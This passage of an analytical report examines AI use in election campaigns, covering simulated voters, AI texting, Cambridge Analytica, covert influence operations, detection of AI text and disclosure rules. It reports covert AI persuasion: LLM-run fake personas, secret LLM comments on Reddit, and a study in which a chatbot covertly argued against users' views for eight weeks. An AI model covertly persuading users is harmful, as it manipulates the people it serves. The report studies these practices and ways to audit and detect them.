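Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and, at 0.05 percentage points per viewer, persuade 21,000 voters for about $2.1 million. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade only 5,500 people.

Meta is a less clear case. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations of at least two statements, a rate of 0.9 per cent. If it reached 130 million adults and the rate held, 1.1 million people would have such a conversation and about 57,000 would change their minds, more than the estimate for YouTube. The cost would be around $4 million. But the rate comes from one small trial run by a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other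 sponsors. Prices might also rise once the people who were easiest to recruit had already taken part.

Small segments make the problem worse. Of 20,000 rural women who saw such an advertisement, about 177 would have a conversation and nine would change their minds. An LLM can hold any number of conversations at once, so the limit is how many of these women want one. A letter to the same women, with the two-point effect from the invented experiment, would persuade 400. That figure is optimistic, but an effect a tenth as large would still persuade 40.

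### Who gains from cheap simulation

Large campaigns probably gain the most votes from simulation. Improving a message by a tenth of a percentage point gains 10,000 votes for a campaign that reaches ten million people and 50 for one that reaches 50,000, and the simulation costs both the same. But a presidential campaign can already afford polls and real experiments, so simulated voters would mostly help it decide which drafts to test.

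Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, argue that cheap chatbots help campaigns with few resources. This seems right for writing, since local candidates can now produce messages they could not previously afford. It is less convincing for prediction, because LLMs answer best on questions that pollsters ask constantly, and pollsters rarely ask about local issues such as a county's maternity ward. Local candidates are also the least able to pay to check the predictions with real voters.

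Cheap prediction also does not solve a small campaign's problem of getting its message to voters. In a county of 50,000 adults, Prolific would have about 20 users if its users were spread evenly across the country. A candidate with $5,000 could buy 100,000 YouTube views, or between about 1,400 and 2,100 conversations if enough people were willing. Under the study's assumptions, the views would persuade 50 people and the conversations between 68 and 105. Volunteers who knock on doors might persuade as many at no cost.

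Foreign and covert actors may gain the most compared with what they could do before. A foreign government that commissions polls in American swing states must involve a polling company and thousands of respondents, any of whom might ask who is paying. With simulated voters, it needs only an account with an AI company or a model it can download and run on its own computers. The gain is more in privacy than in cost. The advantage is limited, though, because anyone can read published polls, and simulated voters are least reliable on the questions those polls leave out. Covert actors also have to pay to get their messages in front of voters, as everyone else does, and pay extra to hide who they are.

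Exposure cost would almost disappear for a company that owned a chatbot people already used. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. One of those companies, or someone able to alter its model, could try to influence an election without paying $2 or $3 to start each conversation.

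## What campaigns and covert operators have been seen to do

Regulators have examined few campaign firms as closely as Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump in 2016. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It found a wide gap between what the firm advertised and what it had.

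### Cambridge Analytica

*Opinion of the Commission* (Phillips, 2019), a ruling by the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the most detailed account of the method. The firm was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the Commission accepted the alleged facts as true.

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, arranged for Americans to be paid a few dollars to take a survey and let an app collect their Facebook data. About half refused access at first. The survey then included a promise not to download names or other identifying information, but the app collected their Facebook IDs anyway. Kogan's algorithm used data from some 250,000 to 270,000 users to find which public pages people with a given personality tended to like. It could then score the personalities of those users' friends, who had not taken the survey, if they had liked enough pages, generally at least ten.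 Kogan and the firm then matched the scores to voter records. The work covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans and cost a little over $500,000, or roughly two cents a person.

This automated the first three steps of a campaign: collecting data, dividing voters into segments and predicting their responses. It also gave the firm a name and address for each prediction, which Simulmatics never had.

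The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed much more. According to Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica boasted that it ran the entire Trump campaign*, an undercover reporter whom Nix believed to be a potential client filmed him taking credit for the campaign's research, data, analytics, targeting, and digital and television advertising. Briant, in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*, told a British parliamentary committee that Nix first claimed to have used personality-based methods for Trump, but later said the firm had used them only for Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the nomination, and for foreign and commercial clients.

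The firm advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. An incomplete list of its data from September 2015 includes about 50 facts per person from voter files, 500 from consumer records, and 3,000 from another supplier that covered only 100 million people. The individual-level files with a stated count add up to about 4,100 facts for someone who appears in all of them. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on more than 80 million users worldwide, a figure that is widely quoted, but Kogan passed on data about roughly 30 million American voters.

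The firm built its models mostly with free, widely used software. They had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO concluded that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

Those doubts are reasonable, because the method had to infer personality from Facebook likes and then infer from personality how someone would respond to an advertisement. Two weak correlations combine into a much weaker one. To use invented numbers, if likes correlated .4 with a trait and the trait correlated .2 with the response, likes would correlate only .08 with the response by that route.

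The ICO suspected that some of the Facebook data had informed advertising in the 2016 election, but it could not determine which data, if any, was used in a particular part of a campaign. It found no involvement by the firm in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union beyond early enquiries, which included some analysis of a party's membership data. Neither regulator tried to measure whether the advertisements changed votes, and the firm never published an experiment measuring this.

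### Simulated voters in the midterms

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) provides the best evidence that American campaigns used simulated voters in 2026. Republican strategists were using Aaru, which builds a pool of simulated voters for a given area, to poll the simulated voters on candidates and predict how voters would respond to advertisements. They also used MiroFish, which takes in polls and news stories and forecasts how an event, such as the end of the war with Iran, would affect opinion. Greenfield sold the Democrats answers to this kind of "what if" question in 1960.

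Both tools automate segmentation and prediction. Users told Axios that Aaru modelled an area's voters well and was much faster and cheaper than a poll. But the article names no campaign that changed a message because of Aaru's results, and it reports no comparison with real voters. Users can judge whether a simulated electorate looks realistic, but not whether it correctly predicts which advertisement would work better.

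Surveys of political consultants measure their use of AI for any purpose, which would include drafting an email, so they don't show how common simulation is. In March, 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones told the American Association of Political Consultants that they used AI every day.

Vendors promise more than campaigns have been documented doing. Robert Tatterson, who runs a company that sells "Voter Digital Twins", Amygdala, defends the tools in *Embrace AI* (2026), written for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. He urges consultants to let software handle focus groups, polling, message testing, writing and targeting, which would be every step except delivery and a test on real people. He argues that campaigns now bombard voters with generic messages that miss their concerns, and that understanding voters better would leave them better informed.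 The first claim is hard to dispute. He supports the second only with his experience of running unsuccessfully for office in Wisconsin, and gives no accuracy figures.

Allen Porter replied to this kind of enthusiasm in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published in the same magazine on election day. Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer may well be right, but "no voter actually gave it". He worries less about absurd results, which a campaign would notice, than about plausible ones that gradually replace evidence. This seems the right worry, because few campaigns will pay for a poll to check an answer that already sounds sensible.

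Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Tech Policy Press about a different concern. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they rely on a simulation to judge public opinion and repeat its results in speeches, voters may believe that their neighbours hold views that exist only in the simulation. Nobody has shown this happening, and politicians have misread real polls too, but voters can at least contradict politicians when they answer a poll.

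### Text conversations

AI texting is much better documented than simulation because the people who receive the messages can show them to reporters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes the clearest case. To support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, a group called Defend Our Courts hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. By the group's count, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded.

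The group targeted people by choosing whom to text. Messages were tailored only once someone wrote back, when the Convos assistant replied automatically from material the group had supplied. There is no sign that anyone consulted simulated voters.

Fewer than one recipient in a hundred responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes the 10,000 replies as conversations, but some may have been requests to stop. At an assumed price of 3 cents a text, each reply cost about $3.30, close to what Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid to start a conversation through Meta advertisements. If all 10,000 people had full conversations and 5 per cent changed their minds, that would be about 500 voters. Taylor won easily, so even several times that number would not have changed the result.

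Nobody reported measuring the effect. Defend Our Courts could have left a random 100,000 people off the list and compared their turnout with that of the people on it, since American voter files record who voted. It would have needed a survey to learn whom people voted for.

Vendors' figures are larger but harder to interpret. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that his firm had sent two and a half million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, as in Wisconsin, but he also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. The two rates can be consistent if campaigns text each person several times, or if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations. Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026.

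People sometimes do work that the marketing implies is automatic. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. But at Convos, the agent also sends the first text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

### Hearing voters, or wearing them out

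People who sell these tools talk about listening at least as much as persuasion. Santalucia says his clients are "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". Tom Carroll of Convos told KSL that his company reports which questions and frustrations come up most often. It also lets anyone who received a text write again at any point in the campaign and get an answer.

This meets Porter's objection because real voters give the answers, but they are not a representative sample. If one person in a hundred replies, a campaign learns what concerns people who will talk to a political chatbot, and it could easily mistake them for the electorate. The conversations are more useful for finding questions the campaign had not thought of than for estimating how many people have them.

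AI texting can still be worthwhile. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. He used AI texting anyway because he wanted people to feel heard, though he called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. A long-shot candidate cannot hire enough staff to answer everyone, and a voter with a question about the maternity ward may be better served by a prompt answer from software than by no answer.

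Others in the business refuse to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that the practice is unethical, and that a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose of personal contact. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, is more concerned about errors. A chatbot can give out false information, or a hostile user can get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both companies sell older forms of outreach and could lose business to AI, but Rifkin's objection still holds, because a badly prepared chatbot can repeat to thousands of people a mistake that a volunteer would make once.

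Voters may object to AI-assisted texting campaigns before the campaigns have much effect. One woman in Ohio who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed". If AI makes texting campaigns easier to run, more campaigns will compete for the same few people who reply.

### Work that voters do not see

Much of the AI use in California's June primary was less visible. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that canvassing programmes used AI to summarise doorstep conversations and choose whom to persuade next. This automates part of data collection and targeting, but it starts from what real people said.

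According to the same debrief, a congressional campaign's two-person engineering team built its own canvassing and phone-call software and placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual price per call. If the figure is right, the campaign saved money on delivering its messages, a cost that cheaper simulated voters do not reduce. It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI, and not every call placed leads to a conversation. Higher Ground Labs also has a stake in such claims, because it invests in campaign technology and wants Democrats to adopt more of it.

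Some campaigns were trying to influence the chatbots that voters already use. In polling presented at the event, 15 per cent of voters planned to ask one about candidates. The chatbots often cited the state's official page of candidate statements, but of the four leading candidates for governor whose coverage the presenters tracked, only one had submitted a statement. Writing one costs a campaign almost nothing, and the voter starts the conversation. But every voter's chatbot draws on the same page, so this is nearly the opposite of microtargeting.

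### Covert operations

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) divides campaign uses of AI into internal operations, voter outreach and deception. Covert influence operations count as deception because they hide who is speaking. AI developers, the US Justice Department and university researchers documented several of these operations in 2024 and 2025.

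| Operation | Documented by | What the operators automated | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company | OpenAI, May 2024 | Writing and translating posts and comments | None above the second of six levels on a scale of spread |
| Iranian accounts posing as American conservatives and progressives | OpenAI, August 2024 | Writing for each political side | Most posts got few or no likes, shares or comments |
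| Russian network of invented people on X | US Justice Department, July 2024 | Creating personas and running their accounts | 968 accounts; no figure for the audience |
| Commercial service with more than 100 personas | Anthropic, 2025 | Writing, and deciding when each persona should comment, like or share | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |

The Iranian operation came closest to segment-targeted persuasion because it wrote different material for the two sides. The service that Anthropic described automated more of the work. Its operators gave each persona a political outlook and let the model decide how the persona would react to other people's posts. They used simulated voters to communicate with people instead of to test messages. None of the four reports measured whether anyone changed an opinion.

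Researchers at Clemson University studied a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an LLM, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, these articles were about as persuasive as those it had published before. However, the participants were paid to read the articles and were not the site's own audience.

The most direct evidence on covert tailoring comes from University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted LLM-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past posts. In draft results from 2025, the comments changed minds at three to six times the usual human rate, but the personalised ones did only slightly better than the generic ones. The researchers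 did not publish the study after users protested at the deception. People in that forum have asked to hear the other side, so the rates would be much lower elsewhere.

### The GoLaxy documents

In 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. According to the documents, its system follows public debate online, builds profiles of individuals, writes material tailored to them and spreads it through fake accounts. The company had compiled information on 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed these claims.

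If the system works as described, it automates the first five of the six steps, more than any other case here. But a company's papers show what it built or hoped to sell, and Cambridge Analytica's brochures are a reason to read such material with caution. Files on politicians also don't show that the company sent messages to voters. The researchers did not report a campaign against the American public, and the documents have provided no independent measurement of reach or persuasion in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

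### Why so few cases are on record

Campaigns have little reason to reveal what they use. Santalucia told NPR that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public will react. They may be overestimating the risk of a backlash. In an experiment with 4,451 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues told some of them about one party's deceptive uses of AI, and the party's favourability did not drop significantly among supporters or opponents. In another of their experiments, learning about such uses increased support for strict regulation, which could give the whole industry a motive to stay quiet.

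Past campaigns have also misled observers about their methods. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that in 2016 Trump's team publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while relying heavily on digital advertising. It suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

Simulation is especially easy to miss because it involves no contact with voters. The lack of a confirmed case in which simulated voters changed a campaign's message is therefore only weak evidence that this has never happened. It also gives no reason to think that the simulations worked.

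The low reach of the known covert operations should also be interpreted cautiously, because developers shut some of them down before they had much time to find an audience, and an operation that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear in any developer's records.

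## What can be detected, and by whom

Outsiders might discover that a campaign consulted simulated voters, used an AI to write its messages, or told different groups different things. They might also discover that many messages apparently from different people came from one source. Different people have the evidence for each of these, and some of it has become easier to find since 1960.

| What outsiders might discover | Who could see it in 1960 | Who can see it now |
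|---|---|---|
| A campaign simulated voters | Insiders | Insiders, and the AI company if it hosts the model |
| A machine wrote the text | Nobody, since no machine could | Experienced AI users and detection software, if the text is long enough |
| Groups got different messages | Anyone who compared speeches, broadcasts or letters | Anyone, for paid ads in a public archive; only the recipients and the sender, for texts and chats |
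| Many messages share one source | Anyone who noticed repeated wording | Mainly the platforms, from accounts, payments and timing |

### Simulation leaves no mark on the message

A letter chosen with the help of simulated voters looks the same as one the candidate's staff chose by instinct. The Kennedy simulation became public only because an insider wrote about it, and this kind of disclosure is now less likely because simulation is cheaper. The 1960 project was expensive enough that quite a few people knew about it, while one staff member can now question an LLM without telling anybody.

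Spending reports might reveal that a campaign used simulated voters. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, matched 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025 against federal spending reports and those of four states. They found 129 who had both reported paying for AI tools and published material the researchers could test. The most common purchases were services for contacting voters or donors, and 14 candidates had paid OpenAI. But a payment to OpenAI does not show whether the campaign used the model to write emails or to question simulated voters. Campaigns can also report AI software together with other technical costs, and they have nothing to report if they use a free tool. If a consultant runs the simulation and bills the campaign for advice, the spending report would probably contain no AI entry.

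### Whether readers recognise AI writing

Most people can't tell LLM-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people judged self-descriptions in six experiments and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. People who use LLMs every day for writing do much better and can point to the phrases that revealed an LLM's involvement. A campaign that sends 20,000 letters will probably reach a few such readers, but they would have to care enough to tell someone.

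AI-written political text is no easier to recognise. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans arguments that GPT-4o had written for four little-discussed policies. Among those told nothing about the author, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

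In a British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew that they had talked to an AI, even when nothing on the screen told them so. This is probably because chatbots write long replies very quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A chatbot may therefore have to be less persuasive to pass for a person.

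### How often automatic detectors are wrong

Detection software is now very accurate on long texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram, a commercial detector, and several general-purpose LLMs. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97 per cent of the AI texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, which is consistent with a true error rate for Pangram of up to about 0.03 per cent on human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller test, in which Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

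The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, and most campaign messages are much shorter, which matters for detection. A simple detector might give every word a score for how machine-like it is and flag a text if the average is too high. Chance variation mostly cancels out in a long text but not in a short one, so more short human texts end up with extreme averages. If the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average for 750-word texts, the false positive rate for texts of that length is 1 per cent. For 50-word texts the standard deviation is √15, or 3.9, times as large, so the same threshold is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and the detector would wrongly flag about 27 per cent of human texts.

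Real detectors are more sophisticated, and the words in a text aren't independent, so this figure is only illustrative. But *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that scores for human text vary more as the text gets shorter, and proposes that detectors answer "not enough text" when they can't be reliable. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the human texts wrongly flagged by the software it tested averaged 221 words, while those classified correctly averaged 421. Pangram requires at least 70 tokens, or about 50 words. The hospital letter, at roughly 225 words, meets that minimum, but a 160-character text message, with fewer than 30 words, does not.

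Text written partly by a person and partly by an AI is even harder to detect, and it must be common in campaigns, where a staff member edits an AI's draft or asks an AI to polish their own. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human-written 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors missed nearly all AI text after further reworking. If a detector doesn't flag a text, that is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote it, though a positive result on a long text is fairly strong evidence that an AI did.

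Gueorguieva and colleagues ran Pangram on the candidates' websites, emails and posts on X, and it flagged about 2,280 of 29,996 texts, or 7.6 per cent. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of human-written texts, about three of the flagged texts were false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent, up to 300 were, or 13 per cent of those flagged. The true rate may well be above 0.01 per cent, because the posts on X were short and the researchers counted texts that Pangram labelled "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher rate of false alarms when it included that label. Pangram will also have missed some AI text, and the data end before the 2026 midterms.

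The candidates themselves disclosed almost no use of AI. A search of their websites turned up only one statement that the site contained AI content, and the researchers found no disclosure in 505 posts whose images their software had judged to be AI-made.

### Labels and what they change

Even if every AI-written letter carried a label, the label might do little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues told some of their 1,601 participants that an expert AI had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages labeled as AI-written were 0.1 points more persuasive than unlabeled ones (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so any effect of the label was small. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a chatbot persuaded equally well when it claimed to be human.

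Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels on conversations between 1,500 participants and a chatbot that said it represented a campaign for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, how it would argue and that it should conceal its aim. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, which also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties.

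The disclosure combined several facts, so it is unclear which of them mattered, and an instruction to conceal something would put most people on their guard. Still, the result suggests that voters care more about the intent behind a message than about whether a machine wrote it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, users had already noticed that, and the required notice does not change how much the chatbot persuades them.

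### Whether different groups heard different things

Simulmatics advised Kennedy on one position for the whole country, so there were no incompatible promises to find. A 1960 candidate who made such promises in speeches or broadcasts took a considerable risk, because reporters could compare them.

Ad archives are meant to make the same comparison possible online. Meta has published information about political ads since 2018 and requires advertisers to prove who they are. A journalist or a rival campaign can look up a candidate's ad about hospitals and compare it with the one about taxes. Finding out whether an AI made the ads is much harder. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that researchers have had to search Meta's and Google's archives by hand for AI material, which keeps their samples small. Television is easier to monitor, and the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising,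 counted nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 cycle.

These archives contain only paid advertisements. Campaigns now send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, and a voter's phone may hold the only copy outside the campaign and its suppliers. Volunteers forward campaign emails to a public archive, but Gueorguieva and colleagues could get only 2,076 emails from it for their whole sample of candidates. Conversations with a campaign's chatbot are the most private, because each voter can read only their own. CBS News reports that the software can conduct thousands of conversations in a day and records what voters care about, so the campaign can read them all.

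Suppose a representative sample of 500 volunteers in a state of four million adults forward every campaign letter they receive. If 20,000 women get the letter about the fifty-mile drive, the chance that at least one volunteer is among them is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 per cent. If only 200 women get it, the chance is 2.5 per cent. Outsiders are therefore much less likely to see letters sent to small segments, whether or not the tailoring works.

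If the campaign has an LLM write a separate letter to each woman, the letters the volunteers collect will differ, but different wording does not show that the campaign is telling people different things. Argyle and colleagues' tailored and general messages, for example, made largely the same arguments in different words. A reporter would have to compare the promises in the letters. An LLM could also make it cheaper to read and compare a thousand letters, provided that somebody has collected them.

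### The EU's rules on political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, goes further than any American rule. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a political ad must carry a label and show who paid for it, what it cost and, if it was targeted, the intended audience. Publishers must keep this information for seven years.

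The regulation also limits targeting itself. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, online advertisers may use personal data to target ads only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent. They may not profile people using special categories of data, which in EU law include religion, race and political opinions. Simulmatics defined its voter types partly by religion, race and party, so a campaign could not profile individual Europeans to deliver online ads to those types. The campaign could still simulate the types and use the results to write a general ad, because a simulated voter need not correspond to any real person.

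Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, before the rules took full effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google withdrew as well. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing and that Meta rejects them when someone points them out.

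Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, describes the effect on Germany in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). Parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. In the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, parties spent effectively nothing, although a few hundred ads slipped through. Who Targets Me argues that losing the ads hurt the centre parties most, because the far-right AfD had accounted for under 3 per cent of the spending. That claim is hard to test from one election. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) found that campaigns in eastern Germany became more varied without the ads but more dependent on what social media algorithms promote.

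Who Targets Me argues more convincingly that Europe has lost one of the few channels where outsiders could see who was paying. On 12 October 2026 the Commission opened a pilot version of a public archive for online political ads, a year after two of the largest sellers had stopped accepting them. Their withdrawal also removed the easiest way to deliver microtargeted ads, so tailored persuasion in the EU has probably become both rarer and harder to observe. Three weeks after opening the archive, the Commission held a meeting with interested parties to review the regulation, announced in its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

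### American disclosure laws

By the end of 2025, 24 American states required labels on AI-generated election content. Nearly all of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" material, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Such a law doesn't require a label on an AI-written letter that describes the hospital plan accurately, or on a simulation of voters. A bill that Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would require a notice or symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, but not on text.

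Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in AI content between candidates subject to a state AI law and those who were not. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, but the researchers do not attribute this to the laws. Most of what campaigns write with AI is legal without a label, so there was little reason to expect a large effect. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democrats' gains in November upset Republican plans to override the state laws, so those laws will probably stay in place for now.

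### Whether many messages share one source

Repeated wording used to be the easiest sign that apparently independent people were working together. Software can break every post into runs of, say, five words and count how many runs two posts share. Copies share nearly all of them. Two posts that make the same argument in different words share almost none, whether two people wrote them or an LLM worded each one separately.

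*TeleTwin* (2026) lists what most methods look for: identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text and posts made close together in time. Software can also compare posts by meaning, even when they use different wording or languages. But similar meaning is weaker evidence than identical wording, because real supporters of the hospital plan will also agree with one another. A union or a party may openly ask its members to post on the same day, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordination need not involve manipulation.

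Investigators therefore combine several signals. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) shows how to allow for coincidence. A computer repeatedly shuffles the record of which accounts shared which items, adjusting for how active each account is and how popular each item is. If two accounts have far more shared items in common in the real record than in the shuffled ones, activity and popularity do not explain the overlap.

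Suppose that two unconnected accounts have a 5 per cent chance of matching suspiciously on each of three measures: links, hashtags and timing. If these are independent, the chance of matching on all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so around 6,200 unconnected pairs would match on all three by chance. Investigators therefore need more evidence, or a whole group of accounts that match one another.

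Only the platforms can see much of that evidence, such as who opened an account, what devices it uses and who pays for its advertising. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes tracking how an account's behaviour changes over time, since some coordinated accounts now vary their language and timing. An LLM can produce new wording at almost no cost, but the operator still needs hundreds of accounts, each with a history. Any attentive reader could once detect manipulation, but detection therefore now depends heavily on a few companies and on what they choose to share with researchers.

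### What AI companies can see

Hosted models create a kind of evidence that did not exist in 1960. The owner of the IBM computer that Simulmatics rented presumably knew how many hours the company had used, but had no easy way to learn what it was asking. A campaign that runs the same simulation on OpenAI's computers sends OpenAI a description of every voter type and the text of every draft letter. AI developers have already used their own records to expose several covert operations.

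They can also search those records on a large scale. In October 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a single week. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent, or about 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

However, a model provider has to know what to look for. Asking how a rural Protestant woman would react to a letter looks much like market research, and campaigns can legally ask it. Even a provider that recognised the simulation would usually have no reason to tell voters or the rival campaign. Hosted models have therefore made simulation more visible only to the few companies that host them.

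A campaign can remove even this possibility by running open-weight models on its own computers. Their text is good enough for the purpose. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, and small open-weight models did as well as GPT-4o.

The text also does not reliably reveal which model wrote it. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the developer behind AI-written stories and articles. It was almost always right about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but right only 35 per cent of the time about eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to Anthropic, so a reporter who trusted that answer would ask the wrong company for records.

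The provider's access is most useful for detecting campaigns and operators that are careless or have little to hide. A covert operator with some technical skill can avoid it, but accounts and payments may still expose the operation when the messages are sent.

A provider could also use its position to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. These participants were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and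 slightly less willing to keep using it. They knew they were in a study, so ordinary users might notice less.

Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could catch such a company by repeatedly putting the same questions to its chatbot. The chatbot in the experiment raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, so an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing it come up at least once. One mention would prove little, since an ordinary chatbot might also raise the subject. The auditor would need earlier conversations with the same chatbot for comparison.
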